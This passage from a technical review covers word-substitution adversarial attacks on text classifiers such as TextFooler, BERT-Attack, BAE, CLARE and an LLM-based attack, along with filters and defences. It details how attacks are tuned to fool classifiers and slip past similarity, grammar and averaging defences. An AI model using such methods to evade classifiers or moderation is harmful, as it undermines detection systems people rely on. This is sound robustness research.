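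Morris looked for more of these failures by attacking the filters directly. The attack replaced words with WordNet antonyms and succeeded if it changed at least three words while keeping the similarity score above the threshold. A language model filtered out antonyms that were much less likely than the original words. In one film review, the attack changed "please", "love" and "young" to "displease", "hate" and "old".

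Antonyms don't always change a sentence's meaning, though. Saying that a film may displease people who hate a kind of movie is close to saying that it may please people who love that kind. The first two changes therefore nearly cancel out, and only "old" clearly alters the claim.

To compare filters whose scores have different scales, Morris varied the threshold and ran two attacks at each setting. One was an ordinary synonym attack on a classifier, and the other was the antonym attack on the filter. Plotting one success rate against the other gives a curve, from which Morris calculates a score called ACCS:

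ACCS = area under the curve / (highest synonym success × highest antonym success)

If the area is 0.105 and the highest success rates are 0.7 and 0.3, the score is 0.105/(0.7 × 0.3), or 0.5. A score near 1 means the filter can block most antonyms while allowing most synonyms.

Morris compared USE with BERTScore, which matches the words of two texts using the vectors BERT computes for them in context. USE scored higher in all nine combinations of three datasets and three classifiers. The gap was clear on SNLI (0.73 against 0.59 for BERT) but negligible on MR (0.383 against 0.382). Morris calls USE effective and BERTScore "nearly ineffectual", but these scores don't support so sharp a contrast. Morris also acknowledges that neither filter scored especially high.

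At any threshold, the synonym attack succeeded more than twice as often as the antonym attack. Morris takes this as a sign that most texts found by such attacks expose real classifier errors. But the synonym attack also took its words from WordNet, where synonyms often match the wrong sense, so some of its successes were probably failures of the filter too. The antonym attack was also harder, because it had to change at least three words.

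Researchers still disagree about what similarity scores show. *Breaking the Reviewer* (2025), which tests language models as reviewers of scientific papers, reports BERTScores of 0.989 for TextFooler and 0.983 for BERT-Attack, and concludes that their changes are "subtle and semantically faithful". But the attacks changed only 7.6% and 13.6% of the characters, so a high score was likely whatever the new words meant. *From Insight to Exploit* (2025) argues that neither BERTScore nor cosine similarity is a good measure of an altered text's quality, and cites evidence that BERT handles antonyms and negation poorly.

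### Better encoders

Herel, Cisneros and Mikolov (2022) argue in *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks* that encoders confuse antonyms because of how they are trained. USE learned partly by predicting neighbouring sentences and BERT by predicting hidden words. This training, like that of ordinary word vectors, tends to place opposites close together, so "This movie is so good" and "This movie is so bad" get similar vectors.

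An alternative encoder averages the vectors that seven small classifiers compute for a text. The classifiers were trained on labelled data for tasks such as sentiment, emotion and entailment. Because the training labels distinguish praise from criticism, the encoder should give the two sentences about the movie vectors that are far apart.

Herel and colleagues compared this encoder with USE and BERTScore as filters in TextFooler and a stricter version of it. Five annotators rated on a four-point scale whether each altered text kept its meaning, and an attack counted as a real success only if the average rating was at least 2.5. Up to 70% of the texts that had fooled a classifier failed this test. The rate of real successes was between 1.2 and 5.1 times as high with the new encoder as with the other two filters.

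The improvement may not carry over to other tasks. The training data included Yelp reviews and film-review sentences, the same kinds of text as two of the four test sets. A filter made from sentiment classifiers should be good at blocking a change from "good" to "bad" in a review, but worse at blocking a change from "Singapore" to "Malaysia", which TextFooler made in one of Chiang and Lee's news items.

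Chiang and Lee's tests also suggest that the kind of training matters more than the encoder's general quality. Two encoders trained on human ratings of sentence similarity separated antonyms from synonyms better than USE, although they still struggled with substitutes that matched the wrong sense of a word. Two stronger general-purpose encoders, one trained on a billion text pairs, did no better than USE. One of the encoders that handled antonyms well carries a notice that it is out of date because its sentence vectors are low quality.

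### Checking grammar

The grammar checker LanguageTool finds many of the errors that word substitution introduces. Morris and colleagues found that 50% of TextFooler's altered texts and 32% of the genetic attack's had more LanguageTool errors than the originals. Some were errors that people rarely make, such as "a" before a plural word, which LanguageTool found 20 times in the original texts and 294 times in the altered ones. In one case, an attack changed "a grating, emaciated flick" to "a grates, lanky flick".

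LanguageTool misses many grammatical errors. Chiang and Lee took 1,039 news items in which it had found no mistakes and put the verbs into the wrong form. For example, "IBM to hire even more new workers" became "IBM to hires even more new workers", and "Phelps won the gold medal" became "Phelps winning the gold medal". LanguageTool found nothing wrong with either example. Chiang and Lee changed an average of 4.37 verbs per item, but LanguageTool reported an average of only 0.97 errors.

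At that rate, LanguageTool detects only about one wrong verb in five, so it will usually miss a wrong verb introduced by an attack that changes one word at a time. If it rejects one change, the attack can try another.

The grammar checker relies largely on hand-written rules, which probably work best for errors with a fixed local pattern, such as "a" before a plural. The error in "Storage, servers bruises HP earnings update" is harder to catch because the checker has to detect that "bruises" has a plural subject.

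LanguageTool also reports errors in ordinary text. It apparently reported errors in most of the 7,600 unaltered items in the AG's News test set, perhaps because of their headlines, names and stray formatting codes. A filter can avoid part of this problem by rejecting only changes that add errors.

### TextFooler with stricter filters

Morris and colleagues tried to find out how strict the filters must be before people agree that the altered text keeps its meaning. They first showed people pairs of words and asked whether replacing one with the other would generally preserve a sentence's meaning. Based on the answers, they raised the minimum cosine similarity between the two words from 0.5 to 0.9.

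They then generated texts at five sentence-similarity thresholds, from 0.95 to 0.99, and collected ten ratings for each of 100 texts per threshold. At 0.98, people agreed on average that the meaning was the same. The similarity scores came from a version of BERT trained to judge sentence similarity, so this threshold is not directly comparable with the USE thresholds. The final attack, TFAdjusted, also uses LanguageTool to reject changes that add grammatical errors.

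The table shows the results against BERT before and after the change. The meaning ratings run from 1 to 5, where 4 means "agree".

| Dataset | Meaning, before | Meaning, after | Success, before | Success, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| IMDB | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| SNLI | – | – | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MultiNLI | – | – | 95.1% | 14.8% |

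The ratings rose on all three review datasets, although the Yelp rating stayed just below 4. The altered texts also became harder to spot. People could tell original MR sentences from altered ones 69.2% of the time with TextFooler and 58.8% of the time with the stricter version, compared with 50% for guessing. But the attack's success rate fell by at least 71 percentage points on every dataset.

Much of that fall came from the filters blocking bad replacements. In ten randomly chosen MR attempts, TextFooler succeeded nine times and the stricter version succeeded once. The new filters prevented the changes to "pompous" and "just", for example. In the one review where both attacks succeeded, TextFooler changed "some clever bits" to "some clever smithereens", while the stricter version chose "some clever traits".

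The filters also blocked a reasonable change, from "a passable date film" to "a presentable date film". Hauser and colleagues raise the same objection to the thresholds of 0.9 and 0.98. People in their survey accepted some replacements with lower scores, which an attack with these thresholds cannot use.

In that survey, replacements with higher word similarity or USE scores were also more likely to be valid. This is compatible with Chiang and Lee's results because the survey covered four attacks, and many of the words BERT proposed were unrelated to the originals. Similarity scores can identify many of those unrelated words, but they are much less informative when all the candidates are closely related to the original word.

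Attacks that still succeed under the strict filters often replace a word with another form of the same word. A minimum cosine of 0.9 favours these replacements, and LanguageTool misses many of the resulting errors. Chiang and Lee show a news item in which the stricter attack changed "Recall Vote" to "Recall Voted" and "world oil market" to "world oil marketed".

Morris and colleagues report that none of the stricter attack's texts contain new grammatical errors, but they measured this with the same program that had filtered the texts. The higher meaning ratings don't rule out errors either, since a reader can agree that "marketed" keeps the meaning while noticing that it is wrong. A classifier that changes its label because of such a small error still has a weakness, though not the one a synonym attack is supposed to test.

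### Which filter blocks the most attacks?

Morris and colleagues also removed the strict filters one at a time. The table shows the attack's success rate in per cent.

| Filter removed | MR | IMDB | Yelp | SNLI | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.6 | 13.9 | 5.3 | 7.2 | 14.3 |
| Sentence similarity | 28.7 | 45.0 | 22.9 | 31.2 | 44.4 |
| Word similarity | 52.9 | 87.1 | 74.6 | 69.8 | 82.7 |
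| Grammar | 11.6 | 15.0 | 5.8 | 9.0 | 15.4 |

(The MultiNLI figure for all three filters is 14.3% here and 14.8% in the main results.)

Removing the word filter had by far the largest effect. Without it, the attack succeeded on 87.1% of IMDB reviews, slightly more than the original TextFooler, even though the sentence threshold was still 0.98. A sentence filter that seems strict can therefore allow most attacks on long reviews to succeed.

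Removing the grammar check raised the success rate by less than two points. The other filters may already have blocked most ungrammatical words, or LanguageTool may have let most of them through. Chiang and Lee's test suggests that the second explanation is at least partly right. Nobody rated the texts from these partly filtered attacks, so the results show which filter blocks the most attacks, but not which one best preserves meaning.

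The choice of filters matters far more than the choice of search method. Under TextFooler's own filters, the genetic search beat the greedy search by only about four percentage points on MR. Under the strict filters, the success rates were only 12.0% for the genetic search and 10.6% for the greedy search. The genetic search needed 4,432 queries per text, compared with 27 for the greedy search. The meaning ratings were nearly identical, at 4.11 and 4.06, as expected, since both methods choose from the same filtered words.

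These figures also show how much results can vary between runs. TextFooler's success rate on MR is 86.6% in the earlier table, as in the original paper, but 91.1% in this comparison, a larger gap than the one between the two search methods. The stricter attack's meaning rating on MR also appears as both 4.18 and 4.06.

### How thresholds change the success rate

Hauser and colleagues also ran their four attacks with an extra rule: the counter-fitted vectors of each replacement and the original word had to have a cosine similarity of at least 0.5. The table shows each attack's success rate with its usual filters and with this rule added.

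| Attack | AG's News, usual | AG's News, extra rule | Yelp, usual | Yelp, extra rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 85.0% | 85.0% | 90.5% | 90.5% |
| BERT-Attack | 79.4% | 20.7% | 93.5% | 49.5% |
| PWWS | 65.0% | 16.4% | 92.2% | 33.3% |
| BAE | 14.3% | 0.3% | 31.5% | 0.4% |

With their usual filters, BERT-Attack succeeded on more than five times as many news items as BAE, although both take their words from BERT. The most likely reason is that TextAttack sets the minimum USE similarity at 0.2 for BERT-Attack and 0.936 for BAE. But BAE also hides the original word and checks parts of speech, which BERT-Attack doesn't do, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the threshold. People also rated BAE's words lowest of the four for meaning, so its high threshold didn't ensure good replacements.

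Adding the extra rule is a cleaner test, because everything else about each attack stays the same. The rule eliminated about three-quarters of the successes of BERT-Attack and PWWS on AG's News, and nearly all of BAE's. BAE was already the most restricted. With the rule added, its replacements had to be among BERT's top 50 predictions, close to the original word in the vector space, and similar enough to pass the strict USE threshold.

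However, the results don't show that TextFooler has better candidates. It already applies this rule and takes its words from the same vectors, so the rule removes none of its candidates. The other attacks have to pass a test based on TextFooler's source of words. A rule that accepted only WordNet synonyms would favour PWWS. Hauser and colleagues didn't ask people to rate the texts that survived the extra rule, so we don't know how much it improved the texts.

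They then tightened TextFooler's own thresholds, always comparing the altered text with the original and not with the previous version.

| Minimum word similarity | Minimum USE similarity | Success on AG's News | Success on Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 25.0% | 49.2% |
| 0.7 | 0.85 | 22.5% | 42.6% |
| 0.7 | 0.90 | 11.6% | 25.2% |
| 0.8 | 0.90 | 7.5% | 11.1% |

Raising the USE threshold from 0.85 to 0.90 roughly halved the success rate on AG's News. Raising the word threshold from 0.7 to 0.8 then cut the rate on Yelp by more than half. The classifier, search method and source of words stayed the same. TextFooler's success rate against the same classifier can therefore be 85% or 7.5%, depending on its filters.

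*Single Word Change is All You Need* (Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues, 2024) counts an attack as successful only if the altered text's USE similarity to the original is above 0.8. Against BERT on AG's News, TextFooler succeeded on 65.2% of texts and BAE on 19.3%. On MR, the rates were 72.4% and 41.3%.

TextFooler's rate on AG's News is about 20 points lower than in the tests by Hauser and colleagues, most likely because of the added threshold. BAE's rate is five points higher, which an additional requirement can't explain. That increase is more likely due to differences in the classifiers, the test texts or the software.

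Xu and colleagues also introduce an attack that relies on similarity scores much more heavily than the others do. For each word in the classifier's vocabulary, they estimate how many texts would change label if that word replaced one of the existing words. The attack takes the 50 most effective words and tries them at every position. It stops after finding up to 50 versions that change the label, then chooses the one with the highest value of

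3 × USE similarity − 20 × (perplexity of the new text / perplexity of the original)

The attack does not use a synonym list or predict words for the position. In business news, for example, the word "online" repeatedly made the classifier assign the technology label. Preparing the attack's list of candidate words requires the classifier's gradients, so soft-label access is not enough.

This attack succeeded on 82.7% of AG's News items and 93.5% of MR texts, always changing exactly one word. The 50 words come from a list that does not depend on the sentence's meaning, yet most texts had a version that passed the 0.8 threshold. This threshold is evidently a weak constraint when only one word changes.

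People still rated these texts about as similar to the originals as TextFooler's, at 4.02 out of 5 compared with 3.93 on MR. They also judged that 93% of the MR texts kept their original label, compared with 69% for TextFooler. Replacing one word with an odd one may change a sentence's meaning less than replacing several with plausible ones. If all the rated texts met the study's similarity requirement, nearly a third of TextFooler's MR texts passed the filter even though people judged that they had not kept their label.

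## Can a candidate set be both fluent and faithful?

Several designs use both the original word and its surroundings to propose candidates. The BERT-Attack paper cites one such design, which comes from research on lexical substitution and predates all three attacks. *BERT-based Lexical Substitution* (Zhou, Ge and colleagues, 2019) uses the example of a gift of wine that is "too strong to drink". The table shows the first four candidates for "strong" from four sources.

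| Source | Candidates for "strong" |
|---|---|
| WordNet | hard, solid, stiff, firm |
| BERT, word visible | stronger, strongly, hard, much |
| BERT, word hidden | hot, thick, sweet, much |
| BERT, word partly hidden | tough, powerful, potent, hard |

Only the last list includes "powerful" and "potent", which suit a drink and keep the meaning.

### Hiding part of a word

When the word being replaced is left unmasked, BERT assigns it about 99.99% of the probability. BERT-Attack takes its candidates from the remaining 0.01%, where Zhou and colleagues consider the ranking unreliable.

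Their alternative blurs the word. BERT converts each word into a vector before processing the sentence, and the method sets about 30% of the entries in the target word's vector to zero. Let x̃ be the sentence with the word w blurred in this way. Each candidate c then gets a proposal score:

s_p(c) = log [ P(c | x̃) / (1 − P(w | x̃)) ]

The denominator is the same for every candidate, so it rescales the scores without changing their order.

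A second score measures how much the replacement changes BERT's representation of the whole sentence:

s_v(c) = Σ aᵢ cos(hᵢ, hᵢ′)

Here hᵢ is the vector BERT computes for word i in the original sentence, and hᵢ′ is the vector for the same position after the replacement. The weight aᵢ is larger for words that BERT connects more strongly with the replaced position. In the wine sentence, "powerful" scores 0.93, "tough" 0.92 and "hot" 0.86, so the score is clearly lower for "hot" but hardly separates "tough" from "powerful". The method proposes 50 candidates and ranks them by s_v + 0.01 s_p.

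Zhou and colleagues then changed the source of the candidates but kept the sentence score, a comparison missing from the original attack papers. They used a benchmark in which people had suggested substitutes for 201 words, each in ten sentences.

| Source of candidates | First choice matches a human suggestion | Human suggestions found in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, word partly hidden | 51.1% | 55.4% |
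| BERT, word visible | 48.6% | 51.7% |
| BERT, word hidden | 43.3% | 46.4% |
| WordNet | 42.8% | 45.9% |

Using both the word and the context worked better than using either alone. The second column of figures matters more for an attack, because an attack picks the most damaging candidate regardless of rank. The sentence score made a much bigger difference than the source of the candidates. Without it, the first choice from the partly hidden word matched a human suggestion only 13.1% of the time.

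These results may be hard to reproduce. Vladika, Meisenbacher and Matthes (2025), in *Lexical Substitution is not Synonym Substitution*, could not obtain the original code, so they wrote their own version. Its first choice was right 16.7% of the time, compared with 51.1% for the original. The lower figure is close to the result without the sentence score, so the two versions may rank candidates differently.

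### CLARE: a minimum probability and a minimum similarity

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Contextualized Perturbation for Textual Adversarial Attack*, introduced CLARE. (They are a different group from the Li and colleagues who introduced BERT-Attack.) CLARE hides the word completely, as BAE does, and fills the gap using a small version of RoBERTa. Its candidate set is

{c in V : P(c | context) > 0.005 and Sim(x, x_c) > 0.7}

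V is the model's vocabulary of 50,265 tokens, and x_c is the text with c filled in. Sim is the USE similarity over 15 words around the change. On average, 42 candidates pass both tests.

A set limited to words with a probability above 0.005 shrinks when the context leaves little choice. Probabilities add up to 1, so fewer than 200 words can pass this threshold. If one word has a probability of 0.9, fewer than 20 others can pass, whereas a top-50 list would still include 49 others, however badly they fit.

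CLARE can replace a word, insert a word after it, or merge two adjacent words of a noun phrase into one. In a news item about the US government's "cybersecurity chief", the candidates for replacing both words with one include "chief", "consultant" and "administrator". TextFooler can't change "cybersecurity" because the word is missing from its vocabulary. CLARE chooses the most damaging of the three operations at each position, then applies the chosen operations from most to least damaging until the label changes.

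The table compares CLARE with TextFooler in attacks on BERT and lists CLARE's figure first. The grammar column gives the average number of errors LanguageTool found in the altered text beyond those in the original.

| Dataset | Success rate | Words changed | Added grammar errors | USE similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 79.1% / 77.0% | 10.3% / 16.6% | 0.25 / 1.23 | 0.78 / 0.70 |
| AG's News | 65.3% / 56.1% | 5.9% / 23.3% | 0.15 / 1.43 | 0.76 / 0.69 |
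| MultiNLI | 88.1% / 59.8% | 7.5% / 13.8% | 0.02 / 0.63 | 0.82 / 0.73 |
| QNLI | 83.8% / 57.8% | 11.8% / 16.9% | 0.01 / 0.62 | 0.78 / 0.72 |

CLARE did better on every measure. (The paper's later tests put its success rate on AG's News at 79.1%, without explaining the difference.)

Li, Zhang and colleagues also tried to make TextFooler more fluent by adding a language model that kept only the best-fitting fifth of the candidate words. On AG's News, the attack's success rate fell from 56.1% to 23.1%, while the grammar errors it introduced fell only from 1.43 to 1.07 per text.

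CLARE's probability threshold affects its results much more than its similarity threshold. Removing the similarity threshold raised its success rate on AG's News from 79.1% to 82.4%. Removing the probability threshold raised the rate to 95.7%, but the number of grammar errors the attack added per text also rose, from 0.17 to 0.71. In the second test, the attack drew 200 random words for each position and relied on the similarity threshold to reject unsuitable ones. That threshold evidently let through enough random words to fool the classifier on almost every text. Since it is also the only part of CLARE that ties a replacement to the original word, CLARE controls fluency much more tightly than meaning.

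Human judges nevertheless preferred CLARE more often than TextFooler for both meaning and fluency. Five people judged each of 300 AG's News items that both attacks had altered successfully. For closeness to the original meaning, they preferred CLARE in 56.1% of responses and TextFooler in 15.8%. For grammar and fluency, they preferred CLARE in 42.5% and TextFooler in 8.9%. The remaining responses expressed no preference. People assigned the original topic to 68.0% of CLARE's texts, 70.1% of TextFooler's and 71% of unaltered texts.

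The judges had instructions to ignore changes to names and numbers, which matter a good deal in news. In one baseball report, CLARE changed "LOS ANGELES" to "Milwaukee NEXT". TextFooler also damages names, so the rule may have helped both attacks. CLARE's lead on meaning probably comes more from changing fewer words, about 6% compared with TextFooler's 23%.

Topic labels are also easier to preserve than sentiment. In the survey of 378 people, only 55.4% of CLARE's texts kept their label. That survey used TextAttack's version of CLARE, which has a different candidate set from the published one. This version accepts replacements with a probability as low as 0.0005, a tenth of the published minimum, and sets no minimum for insertions. It also skips the similarity check for texts of fewer than 15 words.

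Even the published version of CLARE makes fluent changes that can affect the correct label. In a MultiNLI premise, a woman snaps her fingers and says a magic word, "but nothing happened". CLARE changed this to "nothing unexpected happened", and BERT switched its label from neutral to contradiction for the hypothesis that she became frustrated when the spell failed. Under the new premise, the spell may have worked, so BERT's new label is not obviously wrong.

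### Words that appear on two lists

A stricter design keeps only words that are both close to the original and likely in the sentence. The table shows how this might work for "strong" in the wine sentence. The first four masked predictions come from Zhou and colleagues, and the other words are invented.

| Candidate set | Words | Suitable words |
|---|---|---|
| Vector neighbours | stronger, sturdy, robust, solid, tough, vigorous, powerful, potent | powerful, potent |
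| Masked predictions | hot, thick, sweet, much, bitter, weak, cheap, potent | potent |
| Words on both lists | potent | potent |

The one remaining word is suitable, compared with a quarter of the words on the first list and an eighth of those on the second. But the attack now has one word to try instead of eight, and it has lost "powerful", which was also suitable. If each word had an independent 10% chance of changing the label, an attack with eight words would succeed 57% of the time, compared with 10% for an attack with one. The real loss may be greater, because words that change the meaning, such as "weak", are often the ones that change the label. In tests by Hauser and colleagues, a similar rule eliminated about three-quarters of BERT-Attack's successes on AG's News.

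The overlap should be larger if the language model is given the original word. Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi (2020), in *A Context Aware Approach for Generating Natural Language Attacks*, therefore give BERT two copies of the text, one complete and one with the word masked. BERT's training included pairs of texts, so it can use the first copy to fill the gap in the second. The attack takes the top 50 predictions and removes those too far from the original word in the counter-fitted space. It then applies a USE threshold of 0.8 for classification or 0.6 for entailment.

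Against BERT, this attack did slightly better than TextFooler on the same test texts. It lowered accuracy to 9.5% on IMDB, 10.7% on MR and 3.6% on SNLI, compared with 13.6%, 11.5% and 4.0% for TextFooler. It changed 4.2% of the words on IMDB, compared with 6.1% for TextFooler, and about the same share as TextFooler on MR and SNLI.

The improvement in grammar was larger. Maheshwary and colleagues report that their attack reduced the rate of added grammatical errors by at least 30% compared with TextFooler. Their own figures for BERT are 24% on IMDB, 44% on MR and 80% on SNLI, so the claim is slightly too strong. In one review, TextFooler changed "a portrait of grace in this world" to "a spitting of grace in this universe", perhaps because of the phrase "spitting image". Their attack produced "a sketch of beauty in this world", which reads well but describes the film differently.

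Maheshwary and colleagues report no human ratings and acknowledge that some candidates aren't synonyms. Their success rates of nearly 90% on film reviews are surprisingly high for an attack restricted to words on both lists. Pairing the texts may greatly increase the overlap between the lists, or the minimum word-vector similarity, which they don't give, may be low.

Vladika and colleagues use the same pairing for lexical substitution, with RoBERTa in place of BERT. They found that it gave a better balance than hiding the word or leaving it visible. It still produced antonyms, so they used WordNet to remove these and other unsuitable words. Some of the remaining candidates still changed the meaning. For the "chips" that a factory makes, the method suggested "screens" as well as the closer "processors".

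They asked 21 colleagues to choose the best replacements in 60 questions. The paired method's words received 43.8% of the choices, against 34.8% for their version of the partly hidden method and 33.0% for substitutes people had supplied for the benchmark. Some words came from more than one source, so the figures add up to more than 100%. The paired method did only about as well as the human suggestions on the half of the questions that didn't show the original word. This is moderate evidence that people like the words, but it doesn't show that the words keep the meaning.

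Another option is to use one source first and the other as a fallback. *HQA-VLAttack* (2026), which attacks models that process images and text together, favours counter-fitted neighbours because masked predictions rely only on context. It appears to use BERT-Attack's predictions only for words that have no counter-fitted vector. That would provide candidates for a word like "cybersecurity", but with weaker protection against a change of meaning.

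### Training the model that proposes the words

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Semantics- and Domain-Aware Adversarial Attacks*, tried to improve the candidates by training BERT further. They cite two earlier failures on film-review sentences. BERT-Attack changed "the top japanese animations" to "the bottom japanese animations", which reverses the meaning. BAE changed "the performances are immaculate" to "the finances are immaculate", which suits a business report rather than a film review. The first error may have occurred because the library version that Zhang and colleagues ran lacks an antonym filter.

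Their training alternates between two tasks. For the first, they make two copies of a sentence and change the same words in each, about a fifth of its nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs. One copy gets synonyms or other related words from WordNet, and the other gets antonyms. If h is the original sentence's vector, h⁺ the vector of the similar copy and h⁻ that of the opposite copy, the loss for a single sentence is

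L = −log [ e^(cos(h, h⁺)/0.05) / (e^(cos(h, h⁺)/0.05) + e^(cos(h, h⁻)/0.05)) ]

If both cosines are 0.9, the loss is 0.69. If training lowers the cosine with the opposite copy to 0.7, the loss falls to 0.02. BERT therefore learns to separate sentences that differ by an antonym.

In the second task, BERT predicts hidden words as usual, but in texts similar to those under attack. For example, it trains on IMDB reviews before the attack on MR sentences. This should make it less likely to suggest words such as "finances".

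During the attack, however, BERT still predicts a hidden word, so even after this training it proposes the same candidates whether that word was "top" or "bottom". The attack has to rely on the rest of the sentence and a USE similarity threshold of 0.8 to preserve the original meaning.

The new candidates for "performances" suit film reviews better, but few are synonyms. BAE's first ten include "time", "credit" and "billing", while the trained model's include "actors", "effects", "films", "acting" and "director". The attack finally produced "the script are immaculate", which is ungrammatical and praises the script instead of the performances.

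The choice of training method also involved a trade-off between success and similarity. With plain BERT, the attack fooled a BERT classifier on 56.4% of MR texts and had an automatic meaning score of 0.654. Training on both tasks at once raised success to 60.6% and the meaning score to 0.848. Alternating the tasks instead gave a higher success rate than joint training, 65.4%, but a lower meaning score, 0.792. Zhang and colleagues attribute the extra success to a more varied candidate set. They mention asking people to rate the texts but report only automatic scores.

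### Large language models as proposers and judges

An attack can give a large language model the whole sentence and instruct it to preserve the meaning. *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* describes TREPAT, an attack that asks a model to rephrase part of a text and then splits the result into separate changes. In one example, rephrasing "The recent rise of food prices is resulting in widespread discontent" yields three changes: "rise of" becomes "surge in", "is resulting in" becomes "has caused", and "discontent" becomes "unease". TREPAT tries these changes alone and in combination, stopping when the victim classifier's label changes.

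The candidate set therefore contains phrases as well as single words, and each change applies only in the sentence it came from. A word-by-word attack could not replace "is resulting in" with "has caused", because the number of words differs. Splitting the rephrased text into separate changes also lets the attack keep more of the original. On a fact-checking task with a BERT victim, average similarity was 0.82 for separate changes and 0.73 for whole rephrasings, but separate changes succeeded on 44.4% of texts, compared with 64.4% for whole rephrasings.

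These tests allowed only 50 queries per text, which favors TREPAT. BERT-Attack succeeded on 30.9% of the fact-checking texts but on none of the news articles. The articles average 709 words, so BERT-Attack ran out of queries while still ranking the words. TREPAT succeeded on 18.5% of the articles.

Two linguists compared 350 pairs of texts that had fooled the classifier, without knowing which attack had produced them. In each pair, one text came from TREPAT and the other from the best earlier attack for that task and classifier, usually BERT-Attack or its variant with random word order. When the linguists had a clear preference, they chose TREPAT's text on meaning 64% to 75% of the time, depending on the task. On naturalness, they chose it 52% to 59% of the time on three tasks but only 40% on fact-checking. They agreed on 75% of the clear choices about meaning and 63% of those about naturalness.

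So the large language model improved meaning more than fluency, the opposite of BAE's pattern in the survey. The ratings are only comparative, so they don't show how many of TREPAT's texts kept their meaning. Some of the texts were clumsy, such as "their sincerely-held belief beliefs", and the models tended to replace crude or sensitive language with euphemisms that didn't suit the text.

Other attacks prompt a language model for synonyms instead of using a synonym list. *Confidence Elicitation* (2025) describes a baseline that tells a model to swap words for synonyms while keeping the meaning, then has the same model classify the result, repeating this up to 20 times. An attack in *FDLLM* (2025) targets software that identifies which language model wrote a text. It prompts a separate model for synonyms that suit the context, but only for a few rare words. A model may still change the meaning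 even when instructed to preserve it.

A second language model can check the result, but not always reliably. *From Insight to Exploit* uses one to score how similar a rewritten text is to the original. Llama-3-70B gave high scores to many texts that kept only fragments of the original message. The paper recommends GPT-4o instead.

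## Do defences built on one candidate set hold against another, and how do newer models fare?

Developers must first decide which word substitutions a classifier should withstand. Attackers can get around a list of permitted words that is too short by using words outside it, but a list that is too long will include substitutions that change the correct label. For example, a review classifier must respond to the difference between "good" and "bad" to be useful.

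The simplest defence would be to treat a word and its neighbours as one word. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) calculated that this would merge 19,122 words of a 50,000-word vocabulary into one, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". So many words would merge because each has up to eight counter-fitted neighbours, which have neighbours of their own.

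### Training on altered texts

Adversarial training adds altered texts to the training data under their original labels. The early papers tested it against the attack that had supplied the extra texts, which is the easiest case for the defender. Jin and colleagues trained BERT on TextFooler's examples, and its after-attack accuracy on MR rose only from 11.5% to 18.7%. In the BERT-Attack paper, the same approach raised after-attack accuracy on MultiNLI only from 7.9% to 23.1%. Morris and colleagues later found no significant gain from training on TextFooler's examples or on those from their stricter version of the attack.

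Hauser and colleagues tested whether such training also helps against other attacks. They compared three methods:

- **Stored examples.** They ran TextFooler on the whole training set and added its successful texts, 103,026 of them for AG's News.
- **Fresh examples.** They generated new adversarial texts throughout training, using a faster method from earlier work.
- **Random neighbours.** They used gradients to find the most important words in each training text and replaced them with random words whose counter-fitted vectors had a cosine above 0.5 with the original.

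The table shows the success rate of each attack in per cent, with AG's News first and Yelp second.

| Training | TextFooler | PWWS | BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 85.0 / 90.5 | 16.4 / 33.3 | 20.7 / 49.5 |
| Stored examples | 56.2 / 95.1 | 12.5 / 33.1 | 17.4 / 47.6 |
| Fresh examples | 34.5 / 59.5 | 6.5 / 14.6 | 9.4 / 25.5 |
| Random neighbours | 52.4 / 29.8 | 10.7 / 10.5 | 18.6 / 16.5 |

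On AG's News, training on the stored TextFooler examples eliminated about a third of TextFooler's successes but only a sixth of BERT-Attack's. Training on random neighbours produced a similar pattern on that dataset, but on Yelp it cut the successes of all three attacks by about two-thirds. Training on fresh examples helped against every attack on both datasets, but it took 160 hours on AG's News, compared with five and a half hours for random neighbours and 19 minutes for ordinary training.

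These tests make the transfer look easier than it would be in practice. Hauser and colleagues ran PWWS and BERT-Attack with an added rule that each replacement have a cosine similarity of at least 0.5 to the original word, so all the replacements came from the region that the random neighbours covered. They did not test the defences against the usual form of BERT-Attack, which succeeds far more often, and they give no results for BAE against defended models.

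A defender can generate training examples with fewer queries than an attacker, because the defender has the model's gradients. Yoo and Qi used these gradients in A2T, a 2021 attack designed for adversarial training. According to Singh and colleagues, A2T ranks words by their gradients and takes replacements from counter-fitted vectors. Ranking by gradient avoids a separate query for every word, but the classifier still trains only on replacements that are neighbours in the vector space.

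### Disturbing the text before classifying it

Hauser and colleagues added a second step to the random-neighbour defence. The system makes eight copies of each incoming text, replaces 40% of the words in each copy with random neighbours (leaving out stop words), and adds up the classifier's logits over the copies. On AG's News, this step reduced TextFooler's success rate from 52.4% to 3.9%, compared with 85.0% against the undefended classifier. Accuracy on unaltered texts fell only from 94.6% to 93.8%. Under the added word rule, the success rates were 2.6% for PWWS and 3.7% for BERT-Attack.

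The choice of neighbours explains only part of this. When Hauser and colleagues masked 5% of the tokens at random instead, TextFooler's success rate still fell to 14.1%. A greedy attack stops as soon as the label changes, so its texts probably lie just past the classifier's decision boundary, and almost any further change can push them back.

Hauser and colleagues attacked the classifier alone and applied the averaging to the finished texts, so the 3.9% measures how often texts built to fool one system also fool another. A real attacker would query the whole system, see the averaged scores and keep changing words until the average moved. Hauser and colleagues acknowledge this and expect that the randomness would make the search unreliable, but they didn't test it.

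Enhos and colleagues use a related defence that undoes suspicious substitutions. They recorded which replacements made TextFooler's attacks succeed on IMDB reviews. If a new review contains one of those replacements, the defence puts back the original word, producing several versions if necessary, and takes a majority vote.

Although the list came from TextFooler, the defence worked almost as well against BERT-Attack. It cut TextFooler's success rate by 90.5%, BERT-Attack's by 89.1% and PWWS's by 74.0%. It caught only 22.1% of the changed words, which again suggests that undoing one or two changes is often enough to defeat an attack. These attacks, too, had finished before the defence began. Enhos and colleagues did not test the defence against BAE.

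### Certificates for words on a list

A certified defence proves that a text's label will not change, whatever search method the attacker uses. The IMDB reviews that Jia and colleagues studied had a median of 10³¹ permitted versions, too many to check one by one.

They used interval bound propagation instead, which works as follows:

1. For each position, collect the vectors of the original word and all its permitted replacements.
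2. Record the smallest and largest value of each vector entry.
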